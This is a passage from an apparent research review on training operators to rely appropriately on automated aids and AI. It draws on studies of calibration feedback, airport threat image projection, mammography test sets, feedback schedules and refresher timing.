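In the first batch, people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements and had a final accuracy of 45%. People who estimated their score correctly switched in 53% of disagreements and had a final accuracy of 61%. This fits the idea that overrating oneself leads to using the AI too little, but the causation could also run the other way. Someone who expects four right answers and then ignores good advice may score only three, and so count as having overrated themselves.

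Between batches, about half of the participants did a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves. It rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, which could easily be chance. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led some of the underraters to think they were better than the AI, or made them less willing to rely on it by showing its mistakes. The AI was right on only two of the tutorial's four questions, so it may have seemed less accurate than it was.

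Luck could also explain these changes. With only six questions, it partly determines who underrates and who overrates themselves, and people who score well by luck tend to do worse the next time. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as expected if luck were the cause. He and colleagues did not compare either group with similar people who had skipped the tutorial, and across all participants the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy. The drop from 73% to 55% is therefore weak evidence that such feedback does harm.

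*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes three experiments in which people guessed from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first, with 94 people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely had higher rates of both under-reliance and over-reliance on an AI (correlations of 0.40 and 0.34).

The second experiment compared ways of improving calibration in 241 people working without AI. One group practised on 20 cases. After each case, they learned the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and at the end they saw their accuracy at each level of confidence. This group became better calibrated than an untrained group. A group that had to think of reasons why they might be wrong also became better calibrated than the untrained group, but found the task more demanding. Betting on their own answers did not significantly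 improve people's calibration. The untrained group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two successful groups rated theirs, so trainers can't rely on operators to notice that they need this training.

In the third experiment, 117 people saw the AI's answer and its confidence after giving their own. Those who had first practised with feedback more often chose the answer of whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and their final answers were more accurate. Their under-reliance on the AI fell, but their over-reliance did not change significantly.

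Better self-knowledge probably didn't cause most of this improvement. The trained group had seen the answers to 20 extra cases, and their own first answers were right 78% of the time, against 75% for the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they were not significantly more likely than the untrained group to end up with the right answer. They also made more errors than the untrained group when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Siding with whoever is more confident is a sensible rule if both are well calibrated, but it can't prevent those errors. To prevent them, people would have to know where the AI tends to go wrong, as well as where they do.

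In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge how likely it was that each person in 160 photographs was over 21, and gave some participants an AI's confidence score. They did not train anyone. The AI was better than the average participant but worse than the best, and participants knew this. Less able people gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those with accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more, so the largest gains went to people who knew they were bad at the task. Caplin and colleagues calculate that if nobody misjudged their own ability, the AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much as it did. This is a reason to try training, but the estimate comes from differences between people, and training might not produce the same benefit.

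*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found part of the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Those who were less accurate alone tended to improve more with AI, and the relationship was clearer after adjusting for calibration. Radiologists may also need to learn how far the AI's predictions overlap with what they already know, which their own record can't teach them. If the same shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, for example, their readings are not two independent opinions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists overlooked this overlap and also gave AI predictions too little weight.

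Having an AI's opinion can itself improve discrimination. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong if they had an AI's support. With the AI, 8 of 11 scored well on both of the study's measures of how closely confidence tracked accuracy, up from 2 of 11 without it. But the improvement may last only as long as the AI is there, because its agreement or disagreement gives radiologists a clue to whether they are right.

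### An AI that taught people to be less sure

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested what people retain after an AI is taken away. Its 300 novice participants looked at images of white blood cells and judged the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each instead. Finally, they judged cells with neither feedback nor AI.

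Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but each group saw them in a different form. The first group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because it had learned from people's averaged judgments. The second group saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match the AI's real accuracy. For more than four fifths of the cells, the corrected probability was either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

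Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041. This is roughly a drop in the typical gap from 25 percentage points to 20. The other two groups barely changed, though they had also seen the right answers for 100 cells. Learning the answer after each case was evidently not enough to correct their overconfidence.

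The researchers also fitted a curve relating what people said to how often they were right. Leaving out a slight bias towards one answer, it is

actual odds = (stated odds)^*α*,

where *α* is 1 for a perfectly calibrated person and below 1 for someone whose answers are too extreme. In the group with the overcautious AI, the average *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Someone with an *α* of 0.29 who says 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, is right about 70% of the time. With an *α* of 0.55, the same answer is right about 83% of the time. These participants were still overconfident, but much less so.

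The participants had not learned which cells to doubt. Accuracy started at around 70% and rose by three or four points in all three groups, and the gain in discrimination was not reliably larger with the overcautious AI. In a further analysis, the researchers mathematically removed any general shift in confidence and checked whether people had become better at matching their confidence to particular cells. The groups that saw probabilities improved no more than the group that saw only categories. This analysis was exploratory, but all the results suggest that people had picked up a general level of caution from the AI.

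This explains why the most accurate display of an AI's confidence may not be the best one for teaching. An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually show high confidence. An accurate display therefore gives an overconfident novice who is right 70% of the time no example of the doubt that would suit their own ability. A perfect AI would always show 0% or 100%, which is the same as giving the answers.

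The overcautious display would be a poor guide in real work. Suppose the AI shows 75% for a set of cells that it classifies correctly 94% of the time. A well-calibrated operator who is 80% sure of the opposite answer would overrule it, and would usually be wrong. The paper cites evidence that people can make better decisions with an AI when its displayed probabilities are more extreme than its true ones. It recommends separating the teaching display from the AI's true probability, keeping the true probability available, and telling people when a display has been altered.

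The participants were online novices doing one task. The final test came in the same session, so the experiment did not show how long the benefit lasts. It also did not test whether better calibration helped people decide when to follow or overrule an AI.

### Could feedback make operators too ready to defer?

The clearest gains in these studies came from making overconfident people less sure. If feedback on errors lowers everyone's confidence, it could lead good operators to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected.

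*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) provides the best evidence for this worry. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course gave analysts repeated tests with feedback and taught them techniques such as assuming an answer is wrong and explaining why. In one task, the analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population. In the other, they answered true-or-false questions about cities and rated their confidence.

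Before the course, the analysts' ranges were far too narrow, and afterwards their calibration on this task was much better. On the true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence instead of improving the analysts' insight into their own judgment. The study had no untrained group. The course also covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better.

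Such a shift could change how Ben and Carla rely on the aid. Suppose a course lowers everyone's confidence by 15 points. Carla now reports 84% confidence in clear cases and 70% in murky ones, so she overrules the aid only in clear cases and gets 85 right instead of 70. Ben, who needed no correction, now reports 75% in clear cases, so he follows the aid in every case and gets 80 right instead of 85.

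None of the experiments with AI advice clearly shows that calibration feedback increases misuse. In *Are You Really Sure?*, over-reliance did not rise significantly after feedback, but the trained group's better first answers could have hidden a small increase. This risk is probably greatest for operators who are already good at the task and for those who can't check the aid's answer against anything else.

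Trainers can reduce the risk of making operators underconfident by measuring confidence before trying to change it, and by telling operators where they are too unsure as well as where they are too sure. The choice of practice cases also matters. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned their results were, if anything, slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions. A practice session full of tricky cases could lead operators to underestimate their accuracy, so trainers should report accuracy on ordinary cases separately. They should also show the aid's record on the same cases, since operators who see only their own mistakes may assume that the aid would have avoided them.

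## How is feedback given when the right answer is late or unknown?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen or built the cases. At work, an airport screener who clears a bag almost never learns whether it held a weapon, and a radiologist who clears a mammogram may wait years to find out whether the woman had cancer. Trainers can still give feedback by replaying old cases with known outcomes, slipping artificial cases into live work, or auditing a random sample of decisions.

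### The training loop

Wherever the right answers come from, a practice case can follow the same steps:

1. The operator studies the case without the aid and commits to an answer.
2. The aid's answer appears.
3. The operator makes a final decision.
4. The program reveals the right answer.
5. The program files the case under its situation, such as "cluttered scene".
6. The program updates the operator's and the aid's scores for that situation, and shows both with a margin of error.

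The operator's score has to come from an answer given before seeing the aid's, because otherwise it includes some of the aid's skill. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, but copies a 90% accurate aid in half of all cases, will be right 80% of the time and may think the extra 10 points are their own. However, Dzindolet's students neglected the aid more when they saw its verdict last. If operators see the aid's answer first on the job, some practice should use that order too.

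The margin of error depends on the cases where only one of the two was right. If only the operator was right in *c* of *n* cases and only the aid in *b*, the operator leads by (*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*, with a standard error of about

√(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

Suppose that on 50 cluttered images the operator was right 40 times and the aid 30 times. Only the operator was right on 16 of the images, and only the aid was right on 6. The operator leads by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 9 points. The display could show that the operator's true lead is probably between 2 and 38 points, so that nobody treats the 20-point estimate as exact.

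### Where the right answers come from

In a simulator, the right answer is known because the trainer chose the fault, but operators practise only on faults that somebody thought to include. Replayed cases are real, though their outcomes can take years to establish. For example, a biopsy can confirm a cancer within days, but only later screening can show that a mammogram was correctly read as clear.

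When no test can establish the right answer, trainers may ask a panel of experts. The feedback then measures agreement with the panel, so if an operator or aid spots something the experts missed, it counts as an error. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, faced a similar problem when they compared an AI with human readers. In breasts with a known cancer, they ignored any marks elsewhere because these might have indicated undetected cancers.

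Trainers can give feedback without waiting by inserting artificial cases into live work, since they know what those cases contain. The idea predates airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and factory inspection.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million of these fake images. The system added one to 2.9% of bags.

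A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a fake threat to the image. If it had, the screener must examine the image again without the fake. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe another message that appears when a screener fails to report a fake in time.

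Without TIP, screeners would get almost no feedback on finding bombs, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. But Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without TIP, so they could not measure how much it improves detection. Screeners caught a growing share of the fakes over the four years, perhaps partly because they came to recognise them. The airport's two image libraries each showed about 250 objects from four angles. The average screener saw about 690 fakes a year, enough to see each object more than once, and the airport had to replace only some of the images each year.

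Airports can learn something about real detection from TIP scores. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. By a rough calculation from the researchers' model, a screener with a TIP score one standard deviation above average would catch about 85%.

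Screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the covert testers' items, possibly because many fakes are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images, and 34% were rated unrealistic. Some fakes seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of fakes among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those in bags.

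Screeners at that airport caught 88% of all fakes. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the rest. They might also learn to search for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more fakes in packed bags, or showing complete images of bags that someone has checked for realism. Complete images work only where screeners cannot see the real bag, but they let trainers include harmless bags and count false alarms, which was not possible with the TIP data in Buser and colleagues' study.

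The interruptions seem modest. With fakes in 2.9% of bags and a 90% hit rate, screeners re-examine about 26 images per 1,000 bags. Screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may think a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake, which is a more serious risk. Buser and colleagues therefore argue that TIP should not replace covert tests.

European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold. This rule is hard to apply fairly because chance affects each score. In the last half-year of the study, over four fifths of screeners had seen too few fakes for their scores to reach the reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend when scores have consequences.

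*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, some American airports failed to submit TIP results because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. The Transportation Security Administration had not analysed the results it did receive for national trends. It also concluded that pass rates in one of its covert testing programmes were probably too high, so covert tests are an imperfect check on TIP.

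TIP scores only the screener, and the X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosive detection. Where screeners do have this aid, the airport would also have to run it on the altered images to give them both their own score and the machine's.

### Test sets for breast screening

Breast-screening programmes mostly give feedback outside live work. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training mammogram readers, reports that only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in wealthy countries have cancer. Audits of a reader's real results can therefore take several years to collect enough data. Radiologists in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* describe getting some feedback sooner, through monthly biopsy results and a personal report every three months that includes the cancers they missed.

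Test sets provide a quicker check. Readers mark suspicious areas on old mammograms and then see how they did. The table compares the two main schemes.

| | PERFORMS (UK) | BREAST (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1991 | 2011 |
| Typical set | 60 cases, enriched with cancers | 60 cases, about 20 with cancer |
| Evidence of cancer | Pathology | Biopsy |
| Evidence of no cancer | Normal follow-up at three years | Often two years of normal follow-up |
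| Participation | Required for screening readers | Recommended for professional development |

*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 Australian readers from two years before their first BREAST test set to two years after it. The readers' median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 cases, but this could be chance (p = 0.06). The 28 readers whose rates rose had started with lower rates than the 13 whose rates fell, as one would expect if luck explained some of the changes. An earlier study by the team gives better evidence of a benefit, because test-set users improved compared with colleagues who had never taken one.

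Taib and colleagues ran a commercial AI on ten PERFORMS sets that 1,258 people had read. At the developer's recommended setting, the AI detected 88.7% of breasts with cancer and correctly cleared 87.4% of those without, compared with 87.5% and 79.2% for the average human reader. Both the AI and the human readers sometimes flagged the right breast but marked the wrong spot. When only correctly located cancers counted, the detection rates fell to 87.5% for the AI and 83.2% for the average reader. The AI's developer funded the article but had no part in producing it.

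A training program could show readers both scores. Taib and colleagues' comparison did not, because people read the sets between 2012 and 2023 and the AI read them all in 2023.

Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, compared 35 readers with an AI on a 30-case BREAST set. The AI got seven cases wrong, and there were six cases that most readers got wrong, but only one case was in both groups. Independent errors would produce about that much overlap, so the AI and the readers could each catch many of the other's errors. Seven errors are too few to show what kind of case the AI gets wrong. The researchers also chose the AI's cut-off using the same 30 cases, which makes the AI look more accurate than it would on new cases.

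An aid's old score may not apply after a software update. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* uses PERFORMS to compare two versions of a commercial AI. A training program can likewise run each new version on its stored cases before operators use it.

### When practice makes failures look common

Test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, and this can change how people read. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 Vietnamese radiologists a test set focused on a type of cancer they often missed. After seeing their results, the radiologists read a second set. They detected 11.4% more of the cancer cases, in relative terms, but their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) fell by 18.5%. They were better at locating cancers but also much more willing to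 report one. The second set was harder and had a different mix of cancers, so the feedback did not cause all of the change.

To counter false recalls, PERFORMS tried a case set focused on features that do not need further tests. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that 317 readers had a lower recall rate in the regular round after this set than in the regular round before it.

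Even if readers' behaviour stays the same, a recall is less likely to be right where cancer is rarer, just as an unanswered signal from a soldier is less likely to indicate an enemy where enemies are rarer. If a reader detects 90% of cancers and clears 80% of healthy women, 69% of recalls will be right in a test set with 20 cancers and 40 healthy cases, but only 3.5% will be right among 1,000 women of whom 8 have cancer. Real readers recall far fewer than 20% of healthy women, which is one reason a test score does not transfer directly to the clinic.

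The aid's practice score can also mislead if the mix of scenes differs from the mix on the job. In the two-scene example, the aid is right in 95% of clear scenes and 60% of cluttered ones. If half the practice images are cluttered but only a fifth of those on the job are, the aid will score 77.5% in practice and 88% on the job. Trainers can correct the practice score by weighting the results for each type of scene by how common it is on the job.

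### When only alarms get checked

In many jobs, people learn the right answer only for the cases they act on. Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 pumps, 100 of them faulty, and an operator opens a pump only when its alarm seems believable.

| | Faulty pumps | Sound pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, operator opens the pump | 70 | 10 |
| Alarm, operator dismisses it | 10 | 30 |
| No alarm | 20 | 860 |

Only 80 of the aid's 120 alarms were right (67%), and it missed 20 of the 100 faults. The operator left 30 faulty pumps running. But the maintenance log covers only the 80 pumps that the operator opened, so in it, 88% of the aid's alarms appear right and no faults appear missed. This makes both the aid and the operator look more accurate than they are, and the operator has no reason to start checking pumps without alarms.

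A similar problem can distort measures of an AI's accuracy in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of an AI on 737 cancers found at screening and 200 found between screening rounds. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of those found between rounds. Anyone who counted only the cancers found at screening would have overrated the AI and its update. However, some of the cancers found between rounds may not have been visible to any reader on the mammograms.

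Random audits can correct the scores. Suppose a mechanic opens a random half of the 40 pumps with dismissed alarms and a random tenth of the 880 that raised no alarm. On average, the mechanic finds 5 faults in the first group and 2 in the second. Multiplying these by 2 and 10 gives 10 and 20 missed faults, which are the true numbers in this example. The program can then add the missed faults to the running scores.

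A single small audit can mislead, since the mechanic has about a 12% chance of finding no faults among the 88 quiet pumps. After ten batches of this size, the standard error of the aid's estimated detection rate would be about 3.4 percentage points. The mechanic must choose the pumps at random within each group, because picking suspicious ones would exaggerate the number of faults. The mechanic's test must also be better than the operator's, or both will overlook the same faults.

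Audits work best when errors are fairly common. If one bag in a million held a bomb, an airport that searched 10,000 random bags would have only a 1% chance of finding one, so it would need fakes or covert tests to learn how many bombs its screeners would miss.

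## When should the training come, and how often should it be repeated?

Trainers who have practice cases with known answers still have to decide how much practice to give, how often to show the results, when operators should work without the aid, and when to repeat the course. Studies of people monitoring automation have directly tested the length of training and short returns to manual work. Advice on how often to give feedback and when to hold refreshers comes mostly from studies of other kinds of learning, such as arm movements, trivia and resuscitation, so it is only a starting point.

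### How much practice, and in what order?

Starting training without the aid makes sense because operators who have worked alone have a score to compare with the aid's and know how to check its output. Manzey's students learned in this order, but the experiment did not compare it with the reverse order, so the case for it is practical rather than experimental.

More practice does not seem to make people less complacent. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, had 80 non-pilots do three flight tasks at once. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated monitor dealt with engine malfunctions. The monitor missed some malfunctions, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one. After ten minutes of manual practice, half trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60. In the hour-long test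 that followed, the 30-minute group caught 49% of the malfunctions the monitor missed, and the 60-minute group caught 51%.

Chance could have moved that gap by about 9 points either way, so a benefit of up to about 11 points is still possible. The longer training did make participants react faster and manage fuel better. Participants also had to catch the monitor's failures, but the researchers told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks, which may have hidden some of the training's effect on monitoring.

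Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training, with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. They report more complacency when reliability was high and constant, and mention no benefit from the longer training. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews the group's other experiments, where extending manual practice from 30 to 60 minutes did not reduce complacency.

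In another of these experiments, feedback on participants' performance made no overall difference to how many failures they caught, so such feedback may not cure complacency. However, the review describes feedback on success or failure and doesn't mention a comparison with the automation's own record, which Dzindolet's students saw.

The pattern of the automation's reliability affected detection much more than training time did. In the 80-person experiment, participants caught 41% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability stayed at 87.5%, and 59% when it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% every ten minutes. The second group also encountered more failures, but that alone probably does not explain the difference, since constantly unreliable automation did not keep people alert in the 1993 monitoring experiment.

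Trainers also have to choose the order of the cases. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment in which people learned three arm movements. Some finished practising one before starting the next, while others practised all three in random order. The first group was faster during practice, but the second group was faster ten days later, even when tested on one movement at a time. With very little practice, the result reverses. If the same is true of judging images, trainers should introduce each kind of scene separately and then mix them.

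### How often to show the results

A high score during practice can be misleading. In another experiment that Schmidt and Bjork describe, people learned to complete an arm movement in a set time. Some saw their error after every attempt, and others saw a graph of their errors after every 5 or 15 attempts. Those who saw their error after every attempt were the most accurate in practice. In a test without feedback two days later, those who had seen the graph after every 15 attempts were the most accurate.

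Trainers can also fade feedback by giving it after every attempt at first and then gradually less often. In a similar experiment, people with faded feedback saw half as many results as those with constant feedback. They did about as well during practice and better afterwards, even when the later test included feedback. Students learning the programming language LISP also remembered more when they received feedback less often.

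In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed an explanation now known as the guidance hypothesis. Constant feedback steers people to the right response during practice, but they come to depend on it and do worse without it. They may also pay less attention to their own sense of having made an error. Likewise, an operator who learns the answer immediately after every case has little reason to consider how confident they should be.

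Later analyses suggest that less frequent feedback has a small or uncertain benefit. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers covering 2,228 people. They found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or later, and concluded that most of the experiments were far too small. A preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, used 37 studies with 1,145 people. Less frequent feedback gave an advantage of 0.21 standard deviations in delayed tests, which would put the average learner with less feedback ahead of about 58% of those with constant feedback. The advantage in immediate tests was 0.06, but the difference between the delayed and immediate results could easily be due to chance.

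These results give trainers no strong reason to withhold feedback, and operators often cannot tell without it whether they were right, whereas people who throw a ball can see roughly where it lands. If a program reveals only half the answers, the standard errors of the operator's and the aid's scores rise by about 40%. Delaying answers is therefore safer than omitting them. A session of 160 cases might work as follows.

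| Cases | When the program shows the results | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | After each case | 40 |
| 41–80 | After every 5 cases | 8 |
| 81–120 | After every 20 cases | 2 |
| 121–160 | After all 40 cases | 1 |

Operators still see every answer, but they have to rely on their own judgement for longer and longer before each report. Before seeing it, they could estimate how many cases they and the aid each got right. The report should list any seeded failures they missed. Reporting in batches may keep operators' estimates of the aid's accuracy from swinging with its latest result.

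Very frequent feedback can also slow people down. In a simulated task that required a series of decisions, Choi and Myung found that people took longer when feedback was very frequent or infrequent than when it was moderately frequent. They suggest that too much feedback overloads people.

The same reasoning applies to a display that shows running scores while people work. Trainers can leave it on if operators will have it on the job. Otherwise, the last practice cases and the final test should run without it, preferably a few days later, to show what operators can do unaided. Trainers should not base the schedule on trainees' preferences, because in a study of keyboard skills that Schmidt and Bjork cite, people learned least from the schedules they liked most.

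### Short returns to manual work

Taking over from the automation for a few minutes can make people better at noticing its failures afterwards. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes an experiment on complacency in which people supervised automated engine gauges while doing two other tasks by hand, over three 30-minute sessions. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did. A control group kept the automation throughout.

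All the groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a manual period caught significantly more afterwards. The 2008 review by Singh and colleagues describes an experiment with the same design, in which detection rose by about 22% when everyone took manual control and 21% when only those who had caught fewer than 55% of the failures did. In a later experiment, American pilots took over more than once, and detection improved by 29%.

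People chosen because they have just done badly tend to improve anyway, so the result for the group selected by score is hard to interpret alone. The group in which everyone took over does not have this problem, but the control group continued without a break in the task, so the benefit could have come from the change of activity rather than from working the gauges by hand. In the experiment described in the review, the improvement lasted through the remaining 40 minutes of automated work, but the researchers did not test whether it lasted until the next day.

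Switching between manual and automated work seems to do little harm. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 18 adults switch every ten minutes between doing three tasks by hand and having one of the three automated. Six others did all three by hand throughout. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual work. However, only six people had each task automated, so the study could have missed a small loss.

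Trainers should not count on a real breakdown to restore operators' attention. In a second experiment in the same report, the researchers compared constant and varying reliability, and shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had become complacent with constant reliability then caught more malfunctions, but still fewer than those whose automation had varied in reliability.

In live work, supervisors could schedule manual periods for quiet times and warn operators first, as the researchers in the review did with a tone and a message 30 seconds ahead. The aid could keep running with its answers hidden and alert the operator only to serious problems. Once trainers knew the right answers, they could also use the hidden ones to compare the aid's accuracy with the operator's on the same cases.

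### Which manual skills fade

Some manual skills need more of this practice than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they at least sometimes turned off both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer's route.

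The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival, with both systems off, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses but missed 15% of their assigned speeds. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four pilots did not set the final approach course, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

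The researchers also made instruments fail, with the automatic warnings disabled. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but the five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so some errors may have occurred because the pilots' skills were never strong, rather than because they had faded. But the results match a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

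Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who follow along while the computer navigates may retain their skills better, but the correlation does not establish this, because mind-wandering may itself cause errors.

Manual practice should therefore include keeping track of the situation, cross-checking instruments and diagnosing faults, skills people also need to catch an aid's errors. It should also vary the faults. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

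### When to schedule refreshers

People who use an aid every day may still get little practice at working without it or catching its errors, so those skills can fade. Research on other skills suggests how quickly this might happen. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills that involve physical actions. Without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained from training in about 6.5 months, and half the speed they had gained in about 13 months.

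Suppose training raises an operator's accuracy from 60% to 90%. At that rate of loss, accuracy would fall to about 82% after three months without practice and 75% after six and a half. Some skills fade sooner. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' average score on a practical examination fell from 16.3 at the first refresher to 14.8 at the second, two months later. Over the same period they became faster at starting to ventilate the baby, so working quickly does not show that people have retained everything they learned.

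The best time for a refresher also depends on how long people need to remember the material. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, reviewed the facts with them once and tested them later. When the test came one week after the review, the best gap between learning and review was about three days. When it came 350 days after the review, the best gap was about 27 days, and people who waited that long recalled 77% more than those who reviewed the facts immediately. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (2006), which analysed 317 experiments, also found that the best gap grows with the time until the test.

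A first refresher after about a month is reasonable if operators need to remember an aid's weak spots for a year. The exact gap between sessions may matter less for practical skills. In *No difference between using short and long intervals for distributed proficiency-based laparoscopy*, 39 medical students practised keyhole surgery on a simulator, with either one to two days or six to eight days between sessions. Both groups took about five hours to reach the required standard and about an hour and a half to regain it three to five weeks later.

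Spreading training out seems better than giving it all at once. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* found that people retained CPR skills better after spaced training than after a single session, though many studies followed them only briefly and several had a substantial risk of bias. *Spaced Digital Education for Health Professionals* found that spacing online courses improved knowledge retention slightly, by 0.38 standard deviations, across two trials.

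None of these studies measured reliance on an aid. In the Berlin experiment, students who had experienced one early failure checked more throughout a two-hour session, but that is weak evidence that they would still do so a month later. A first refresher after a month and another within six months would be a sensible starting point, and trainers could then adjust the timing by testing their own operators. Each refresher should begin with test cases, before any reminder or feedback, because even a little practice restores some of the lost skill. If operators follow more wrong advice or reject more good advice than they did at the end of the course, the next refresher should come sooner.

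### Civil aviation rules and guidance

Aviation regulators treat some skills as fading faster than others. Casner and colleagues describe US rules that let pilots fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but bar them from flying by instruments after six months.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also recommends practices to airlines for manual flying, managing automated systems and monitoring the flight in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which it lists as active. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the draft guidance proposed more opportunities for manual flying because crews still had difficulty managing automation. Casner and colleagues' findings suggest that those opportunities should include navigation and fault diagnosis as well as handling the controls.

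The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006) lets airlines replace a fixed number of training hours with training and evaluation to a standard of proficiency, based on a detailed analysis of the job. This approach suits training with aids, since the extra half hour of training in the experiments by Singh and colleagues brought no clear improvement in monitoring. For example, an airline could require pilots to catch a certain share of seeded errors and accept a certain share of correct advice.

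### Retraining after a software update

An update to the aid can make earlier training harmful even if the aid's overall accuracy stays the same. For the operator who searches clear and cluttered scenes for vehicles, a new version might do better in clutter but worse in clear scenes, which make up 80% of the images.

| | Clear scenes | Cluttered scenes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 90% | 80% | 88% |
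| Aid before the update | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Aid after the update | 87.5% | 90% | 88% |

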